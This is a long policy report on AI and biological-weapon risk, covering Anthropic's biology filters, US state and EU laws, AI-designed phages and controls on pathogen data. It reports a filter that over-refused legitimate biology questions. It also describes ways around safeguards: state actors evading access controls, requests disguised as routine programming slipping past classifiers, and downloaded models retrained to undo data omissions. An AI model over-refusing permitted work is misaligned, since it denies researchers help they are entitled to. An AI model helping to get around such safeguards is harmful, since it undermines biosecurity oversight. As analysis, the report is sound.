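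Fable 5's filter was much less discriminating than this at launch, and the release quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Users lost less than they would have from an outright refusal, because a capable older model still answered them. But Anthropic had advertised Mythos 5 as speeding up parts of drug design about tenfold, and the biologists who would gain most from the new model could not use it.

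In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter and reported that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the older model. Patients could now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

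Companies mainly respond with vetted access, which lets approved scientists use a model with fewer restrictions. In 2025 Anthropic offered exemptions from its filters to organisations it already knew, after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. It continued to monitor them and could restore the filters. Its later Life Sciences Verification Program offers researchers more permissive versions of several models, but was still invitation-only in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Its most capable model for life sciences, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also available only to vetted organisations.

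Vetting is more precise than a filter because it takes into account who is asking as well as what they ask. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked some dual-use research on its models to state actors who routinely get around its access controls, and then concluded that it would need evidence about people's accounts and institutions to decide who should get such help. But a well-known university can prove its legitimacy more easily than a new company or a laboratory in a poor country can. Vetting also doesn't stop an insider with real credentials.

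### Companies as their own judges

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models to help train them. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company introduced ASL-3, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often inadequately, and the platforms had not logged the material that the filters should have caught.

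Anthropic then had another Claude model search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real danger, but raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and warned that similar problems might remain undiscovered.

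Supporters and critics of self-regulation can both cite this episode. Anthropic missed a hole in its main biological safeguard for 11 months and published a reassuring risk report during that time. But it also found the problem, investigated it and told the public. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but would not have expected the company to admit them all. No rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic's record may look worse partly because outsiders can see more of it.

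An outside review would make the ratings easier to trust. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request one for each risk report, but it did not request one for the August report. Company frameworks also began as voluntary promises, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out when Opus 4 was released. But some laws now require developers to publish their frameworks.

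### Rivals without the same safeguards

A user whom Claude turns away can try another company's model. If competitors have weaker filters, a careful company annoys its customers while attackers go elsewhere. Companies' testing varied widely in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human trial of biological uplift, though the count evidently leaves out OpenAI's 2024 study.

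Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. Since February 2026, its risk reports have considered both how much danger its models add beyond what competitors already offer and how much danger there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The added danger can fall simply because rivals become more careless. Anthropic has therefore promised to keep at least ASL-3 protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

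That promise is most useful while Anthropic's models are ahead. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to 12 months, a filter on a new frontier model can keep its extra biological abilities from most attackers for about that long. After that, an attacker can download a model with similar abilities, while a biologist who uses Claude may still be waiting for approval.

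## Laws that name biological weapons

A company that writes its own safety policy can also loosen it, and a careless competitor doesn't have to write one. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have tried to address both problems by law. Every version of their bills mentions biological weapons and describes the harm to prevent in similar terms. The bills differ much more in what they require of developers and in whether they let anyone stop the release of a dangerous model.

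### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), begins its definition of that term with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons made or used "in a manner that results in mass casualties". It gave no number for mass casualties. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which applies the marginal-risk argument.

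The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol that included tests for critical harm. The tests would have had to cover what people could do by altering the model, for instance by removing its safeguards. OpenAI voluntarily ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss a year later.

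The bill's strictest provision would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Developers would not have needed official approval before a release, but the state's attorney general could have sued and sought an injunction. Fines for the most dangerous violations could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat violations, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. A new Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, would have approved changes to the list of covered models.

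Supporters of California's SB 1047 used biological weapons as a concrete example of what they feared. According to the bill's findings, AI could help create weapons of mass destruction, and Fortune (2024) described the bill as a curb on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Supporters also had other worries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who listed worsening inequality, misinformation, and loss of control over AI among the dangers.

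Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, and the evidence on biology at the time supported their position. The RAND and OpenAI studies of early 2024 had found no significant uplift. In July, the federal government's advisers on open models found too little evidence to justify restricting them. Support in the state Senate fell from 32–1 on an early version to 30–9 on the final one, and the Assembly passed the bill 48–16, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

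Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention biological weapons. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's design. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

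Newsom's point about small models is a good one in biology. Training the protein model ESM3 took about a hundredth of the computation needed for SB 1047 to apply. His point about high-risk settings is much weaker there, because a chatbot would help someone plan a biological attack by answering questions, its most basic function.

### What California passed instead

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures "more than 50 people" or causes "more than one billion dollars" in property damage. A model could create such a risk, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22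 people, five of whom died, so the same attack would fall below the casualty threshold.

SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, unless the only other source is another foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's open model gives the same one. SB 1047 would have allowed that excuse if the rival's model was too small for the bill to cover. The difference matters because comparisons with rivals' models are central to the case for open release.

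Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how they test for and address catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect whistleblowers.

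SB 53 does not give anyone the power to stop a model's release, but the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law restricts models only through the developer's own promises. If a company's framework commits it to testing for biological uplift before release, skipping the test is a violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to change the framework quietly. Anthropic raised its threshold for novel biological weapons two weeks before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

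Newsom's complaint about small models, which he gave as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but covers only general-purpose models, so it exempts very large specialised biology models that SB 1047 could have covered. The complaint therefore can't explain why he accepted SB 53. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 has no release ban, no compulsory audits and much smaller fines.

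### New York's stronger bill and its replacement

In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was closer to SB 1047. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records that the bill defined critical harm as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by an AI model that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed the attorney general to seek injunctions. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047 implied for the cheapest model it covered.

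One clause would have made the RAISE Act hard to enforce after a biological attack. When someone else caused the harm, the developer was responsible only if that person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. A biological attack always involves another person, and almost no chatbot users are attackers. A prosecutor might have been able to show that misuse was possible, but would have found it much harder to show that it was probable.

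New York's RAISE Act passed the state Senate almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. While Governor Kathy Hochul was considering it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". In a statement published by the New York State Senate (2025), the sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, replied that he was right and that this was why they had introduced the bill.

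Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but negotiators replaced much of its text with language from California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The replacement, introduced in January (New York State Senate, 2026), lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 people. It also dropped the release ban and the injunctions, and cut the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

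New York kept some duties that California lacks. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office can add reporting rules. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's ownership and contact details, not the safety of its models, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

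### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, closely follows the definitions in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It uses the same casualty threshold of "more than 50 people". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies a yearly audit by an independent third party as the main addition.

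The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, starts the audits in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can see unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report.

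An auditor can therefore confirm that a company ran every biological test it promised, without the auditor judging whether the model is safe. A company with a weak framework can pass by following it. The audits could still catch failures. Anthropic's biological filters were missing from its contractors' platforms for 11 months, and an outsider examining its internal controls might have noticed sooner.

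| Bill or law | Dead or seriously injured | Power to stop a dangerous release | Largest fines for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | Court injunction | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | Court injunction | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | More than 50 | None | $1 million |
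| RAISE Act, as rewritten in 2026 | More than 50 | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, signed 2026 | More than 50 | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply and lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code sets no casualty threshold. Its test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the damage they could do, which roughly matches the distinction between novice and expert uplift.

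Companies that sign the code promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But the AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. None of the three American state laws gives officials a comparable power. The European rules may not cover specialised biology models.

American and European rules are otherwise fairly similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments recur in both American and international rules.

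### Anthropic's proposal for compulsory testing

Anthropic supported all three state laws, then argued in June 2026 that they were no longer enough. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so early rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks, while disclosure would provide evidence for better laws later. This argument is reasonable but somewhat at odds with his 2023 Senate testimony, when he asked Congress to require safety tests before release. The evidence he cites for going further in 2026 is mainly about hacking, and he treats biology as a danger that might follow.

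The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which all the state laws name.

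Within six months of the law's passage, each company would have to start using an independent evaluator with access to its most capable models and its unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would check whether the company kept its promises, as an Illinois auditor does, and would also publish an opinion on how dangerous the models are. To discourage companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

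Anthropic is less definite about blocking models, and offers options that legislators could combine. A government agency might act if a company had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the company or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, or require it to go to court first.

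These limits would make it harder for a government to punish a company it disliked. They also make the scheme weaker than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator reviews the company's regular risk reports, but the basic duties don't require the company to wait for that review before releasing a new model. A block could easily come after release, which would be too late for an open-weight model.

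Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as a significant biological risk, using benchmarks that have become too easy and laboratory trials that finish too late. These flaws would make any decision to block based on their findings less reliable.

Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The revenue and spending thresholds exempt small competitors, which weakens the first accusation. But Anthropic already publishes most of the documents it wants the law to require, so some of its large rivals would have more to change.

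### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The bill keeps the states' threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion, but replaces their weapons test of expert-level assistance with one of "assistance that is not publicly available". The new test emphasizes what the model adds, though a model that gathers scattered public facts into a usable explanation might be hard to classify.

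Under the bill, companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to publish safety frameworks and have yearly audits. Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess companies that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion. These assessors would have a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

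The assessors would judge whether a company had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A model's likely contribution to vaccines could therefore help justify releasing it despite some biological risk. The state laws don't require this comparison. The comparison would be hard to do well because estimates of the risk vary widely, as they did in the survey by Parry and colleagues.

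Another federal proposal would require CAISI, the government's testing institute, to evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and a company could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff and equipment to finish evaluations on time. The paper suggests that government assessors might be faster than a new private industry because they would have only about five leading laboratories to cover.

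The current Congress has little time to act on any of these ideas before it ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also weaken the existing rules by overriding state laws (pre-emption). In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that President Trump has continued to urge Congress to replace state rules. His supporters argue that companies shouldn't have to comply with a different law in every state.

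That argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI regulation in general, because the three state laws are similar. The largest practical difference is the audit Illinois would require. The Illinois bill would let companies follow a designated federal law instead, but only if that law required equivalent audits. A federal standard copied from SB 53 could therefore simplify compliance mainly by removing the audit requirement, the strictest duty any state has imposed.

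Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) opposes such a standard, arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient", and notes that companies themselves have reported growing biological risks. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a law at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's own framework. The CAISI plan would not meet that test because it includes no power to block a model.

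### Did biology persuade legislators?

All these definitions include biological weapons, and most of the bills passed by large majorities. But the votes can't show how much the biological threat alone persuaded legislators, because every bill also covered harm from AI acting without supervision, and most named cyberattacks.

The wording about biological weapons also changed very little, although the outcomes differed greatly. Legislatures in both California and New York approved bans on releasing dangerous models. California's governor vetoed the ban, while New York's was removed in negotiations, despite Altman's warning, before the governor signed the law. If the threat persuaded legislators, it persuaded them to accept considerably more than became law. The rewritten New York act repeats California's legislative findings almost word for word but leaves out the mention of biological attacks.

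Cost explains the difference between the bills better. According to the legislative findings in both California and New York, the major developers had already "voluntarily established" safety frameworks. A company can meet the reporting duty for a new model with the system card it would have published anyway. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said developers should have to give more detail about their tests. The law requires more of companies that had published little, which is a good reason to have it, but those companies did not have the most influence on the standard.

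This explanation fits Illinois least well. The state's bill requires audits, which add a real burden, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes fierce lobbying by the technology industry, though not by Anthropic or OpenAI. The bill still passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to NBC News figures cited by anintent (2026). *Show Your Work* also attributes the removal of a similar audit requirement in New York to industry influence. It says the requirement was removed after the legislature passed the bill, but the text passed in June 2025 already had no audit clause.

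So legislators were willing to impose some burdens over the industry's objections, at least when two of the leading developers did not object. An audit costs a company money and may embarrass it, while a blocked release could deprive it of a product in which it has invested hundreds of millions of dollars. A bill that let officials block a model for biological risk alone would be a clearer test of biology's influence.

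## AI-designed viruses and specialised biology models

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto, used AI to design complete viruses and then grew 16 of them in a laboratory. *Science* published their study, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), on 6 August. The researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. California's SB 53 would not cover these models because it applies only to general-purpose models.

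The viruses are bacteriophages, or phages, which infect only bacteria. These ones infect E. coli and closely resemble a natural phage that biologists have studied for decades. They are intended for medical use. Doctors already treat some persistent infections with phages, and interest in the treatment has grown as more bacteria resist antibiotics. But bacteria can become resistant to phages too. In the study, a mixture of the AI-designed phages quickly overcame resistance in two strains of E. coli, while a mixture of natural relatives did not.

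Treatments are still a long way off. Simon Jackson, who leads a phage therapy group at Waikato University, welcomed the work in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, but said researchers still have to design larger phages, reliably control which bacteria they infect, and prove they are safe and effective in patients.

The novelty of the viruses is also easy to overstate. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, says in *This A.I. Just Created Viruses Not Found in Nature* (Zimmer, 2026) that they rely on the same biology as natural species and tend to be very similar to them. Zimmer also reports that Evo generated 700,000 candidates, of which the researchers made 285. Sixteen of those, about one in 18, worked. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on unpublished research, found the laboratory work convincing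 but wanted comparisons with simpler methods, without which it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

King and colleagues posted the study as a preprint, a paper not yet through peer review, in September 2025, 11 months before it made the news. The preprint and the Science paper report the same result, so citing them as two steps in a rapid advance counts it twice. The preprint also caused alarm. Two writers in the Washington Post warned that society was "nowhere near ready" for AI that can create a working virus, as quoted in Futurism's *Going Viral*.

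### From a laboratory result to calls for controls

Tom Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, health security researchers at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a commentary in the same issue of Science that AI can now compose viral genomes, but "the governance to safely steer it does not" yet exist. According to the Irish Examiner's *Safety fears as scientists make first viruses designed by AI*, they said that nobody should pursue similar work on pathogens of humans, animals or plants. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) reports that they also praised the Stanford team's precautions.

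The team took those precautions voluntarily. In late July the US government had announced a policy against experiments that make biological agents more harmful. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told Zimmer that the policy does not prohibit computer-based work "unless it involves an entity of concern". Officials can easily recognise smallpox as such an entity, but Hanke pointed out that scientists have no agreed way to judge a virus that has never existed.

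News coverage of the commentary mentions no treaty, and the clearest calls for international action came earlier. In 2025 more than 35 experts asked governments, companies, scientists and funders to act together on AI and biology (NTI, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*). *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in Science, proposed that national governments set mandatory rules for advanced biological models. People who already wanted such rules could cite the phages as a concrete example.

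Common Dreams, an American news site, discussed the phage study alongside the much broader fear that a future superintelligent AI might create biological weapons on its own and threaten humanity's existence. The study is poor evidence for that, because Evo has no goals and cannot hold a conversation, and people chose the target, selected the designs and did the laboratory work. It better supports the narrower claim that a specialised model can now design a whole working virus, at least a very small one with well-studied relatives.

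### Small, academic and free to download

Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The survey's researchers examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier ones.

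Many of these tools are also cheap to build. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took four months to build Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 at predicting molecular structures. They add that training AlphaFold 2, an earlier version, probably cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. A law that applies only above 10²⁶ training operations, or above $500 million in revenue, does not cover developers like these. If legislators lowered the thresholds, they would also regulate many university laboratories whose models are harmless.

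Safeguards designed for chatbots do not transfer well to genome models. A company can train a chatbot to refuse a request about weapons because the user has to describe it in words. A genome model receives a stretch of DNA and continues it. Chan and colleagues explain that it cannot refuse because it has no representation of what the user wants the result for. Its developer has to control who can use the model, what data goes into it, or what happens to the designs afterwards instead. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warned in 2024 that policies designed for chatbots might do little about these tools.

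Developers seldom test biological AI models for security risks before release. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to do such testing, but Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 2.5% of releases included it. Evo 2 and ESM3 were among the exceptions.

Some people conclude from this that the rules have a gap and that governments should regulate small biological models as well, while others conclude that restricting large models doesn't address the problem.

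### Kaelber's doubts about pacing

Jason Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses jump between species, is closer to the second view. In an October 2026 article, he says he thinks AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks, and that moderately skilled people could use them to change the properties of existing viruses. But he rejects the idea that AI will soon invent a civilisation-ending virus. He says the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing, and that nobody can make one without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain.

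Kaelber's evidence that the danger is growing is the rising success rate of AI designs. He says the best methods for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target produced about one working design in a thousand in 2022, but by 2025 about half worked. A team testing 20 designs would almost certainly have failed at the old rate but could expect ten successes at the new one. Projects will therefore keep needing fewer people and less money. The same change helps people who design medicines, and Kaelber expects cures to arrive before harms.

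He concludes that pacing frontier models or strengthening their safeguards would probably do much less against biological threats than against hacking, because the AI tools that matter most for biological design are not chatbots. His strategy centres on being able to stop pandemics of known viruses, with a few AI-specific measures added.

This is a good argument against expecting a slowdown at a few large companies to stop progress in biological design, but it is less convincing about biological threats as a whole. If the near-term danger comes mainly from known viruses, as Kaelber says, then practical help with known laboratory procedures matters too, and chatbots are good at explaining those. General models are also catching up in design. Mythos 5 succeeded with the gene-therapy virus, and Chan and colleagues report that a Claude model, working on its own, designed new proteins that worked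 in laboratory tests.

### Agents that run the tools

Righetti and colleagues make the main counter-argument. Specialised models used to be too hard for most beginners to use, because they had to install the model, prepare the data, write code and interpret the output. General-purpose AI agents can now do much of this, and they also let experts try many more designs than before. In 2023, Sandbrink considered this combination of tools the most worrying.

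Some evidence comes from legitimate research, where CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents described by Chan and colleagues, helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build frontier models, published a preliminary brief on the risks, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, in July 2026.

Agents may also help people build new biological models, since the work is largely ordinary machine-learning engineering. Righetti and colleagues therefore want AI companies to test whether their agents could help someone create or alter a dangerous biological model. They say companies do not appear to do this systematically. A classifier that checks for questions about pathogens could easily miss a request that looks like routine programming.

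If agents are what make specialised tools usable, restricting frontier models would also restrict access to those tools, which somewhat weakens Kaelber's distinction. But the agents that Righetti and colleagues tested were on general sale in March 2026, and pacing would delay better agents without withdrawing the existing ones. Righetti and colleagues also give governments advice close to Kaelber's position. They recommend guarding physical supplies and dangerous data, and expect these safeguards to hold up better than model refusals as agents improve.

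### Biologists who think the danger is overstated

Some biologists doubt that there is much of a threat. Kaelber names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, whom he describes as AI experts with experience in designing synthetic viruses. He summarises the dismissive view as follows: designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and even a government would need an unfeasible amount of top expertise to produce one. Kaelber thinks this attitude breeds complacency, but he does not dispute that those who hold it know the field.

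Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, said in the Science Media Centre collection that he considers the risk from genome models lower than that from chatbots. He noted that only 16 of the phage designs worked, and that the researchers had to test each one in the laboratory to find out which. He finds it hard to imagine such a model producing viable genomes "out-of-the-box". He also doubts that the success rate will improve dramatically, because genetic data is limited.

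Unlike a virus that only infects bacteria, one that threatened people would need to multiply in human cells, spread between people and get past the human immune system. A change that helps with one of these may hurt another. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found every phase of creating new self-replicating agents challenging, from design through building to testing. Testing may be the hardest to speed up with software. King and colleagues could see within hours whether a phage killed bacteria, but experiments in a dish cannot show whether a virus will spread through a population.

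The sceptical case is weakest where it relies on present success rates. A rate of one in 18 is low, but it is much better than the one in a thousand that Kaelber gives for protein design in 2022, and the protein design rate rose about 500-fold in three years. Success with whole genomes may not improve as quickly. In Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Allison Berke of the RAND Corporation said that researchers do not have a good sense of how quickly the ability is developing. The sceptics also focus mostly on entirely new viruses, while Kaelber is mainly worried about altered versions of existing ones.

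### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Evo 2's developers kept viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. This is the only targeted measure in this dispute that has constrained a model, and the developers adopted it voluntarily. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 performs poorly on tasks involving human viruses, and that ESM3 became noticeably worse at virus-related tasks after its developers removed viral proteins from its training data.

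However, anyone who can download the model may be able to partly undo the omission. Righetti and colleagues report that an AI engineer with no background in biology did so with the help of a coding agent. They think this model probably still poses little danger, because other public models already do better at the relevant tasks, but they worry that developers will rely on the same safeguard for more capable models.

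King and colleagues lost nothing by leaving these viruses out, since they wanted phages. Vaccine researchers would lose a good deal, because a model trained without human viruses is least useful to people trying to protect humans from them. Chan and colleagues recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict how the virus would evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Vaccine researchers could train the model further on the missing data, which would take time and computing, but so could an attacker. The omission therefore gives little protection if a competent vaccine laboratory can easily retrain the model.

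### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the most dangerous data before it reaches any developer. Their Biosecurity Data Levels sort data about pathogens into five tiers:

| Level | Data covered, in outline | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | None |
| 1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
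| 2 | What lets animal viruses cross between species or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would send their programs to a secure computing centre and take away only results that had passed a check. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. The rules would apply only to new data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

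Controlling access to data makes economic sense. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the Protein Data Bank, the collection of experimental results that AlphaFold 2 depended on, cost about $12 billion over several decades. If a model costs thousands of dollars to train and its data costs billions to collect, the data is easier to guard. Effective control of data might even make it safer to release models openly, since people who downloaded a model would lack the data needed to make it dangerous.

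The scheme assumes that a model needs detailed measurements of what makes a virus harmful. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models work with genetic sequences alone, and they cite the phage preprint as an example. If models can infer what makes a virus harmful from public sequences, guarding new measurements would achieve much less, and the scheme would need revision.

The restrictions would mainly make vaccine research slower and more expensive. Vaccine designers need to know how a virus evades immunity, which is level 3 data. Bloomfield and colleagues note that existing NIH committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and that scientists find some of the decisions arbitrary. They propose guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal, and public funding for the secure centres so that small laboratories can comply. They would also lift the restrictions for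 any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but this would not help teams preparing vaccines in advance, when a delay of a few months is easiest to overlook.

A single country could not make the scheme work for long, because data crosses borders easily and a company refused access in one country could seek it in another. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore say that every nation with significant biological laboratories would eventually have to adopt similar rules. They are more hopeful about this than James Lewis is about a treaty to limit AI, because they think no country benefits when such abilities spread.

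### ESM3 and European law

Dangerous biological models probably fall outside the European legal category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", even though it seems to suit them. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. The smallest version of ESM3, a protein model, is free to download for research, while the larger versions run on EvolutionaryScale's servers behind a safety filter.

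The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply only to "general-purpose" models, which must show "significant generality", a phrase the Act does not define. The European Commission's guidelines suggest two signs of generality, which are training with more than 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language. ESM3 fails this test because it generates proteins, not language. Yet the Act's drafters evidently had such models in mind, since the Act lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output to consider when judging systemic risk.

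Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest version of ESM3 exceeds the computing threshold tenfold, at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which anyone can download, has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion units of data. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each unit of training data, gives it only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. If that estimate is right, the smallest version meets neither the computing threshold nor the language requirement, and dropping the language requirement would not be enough to cover it.

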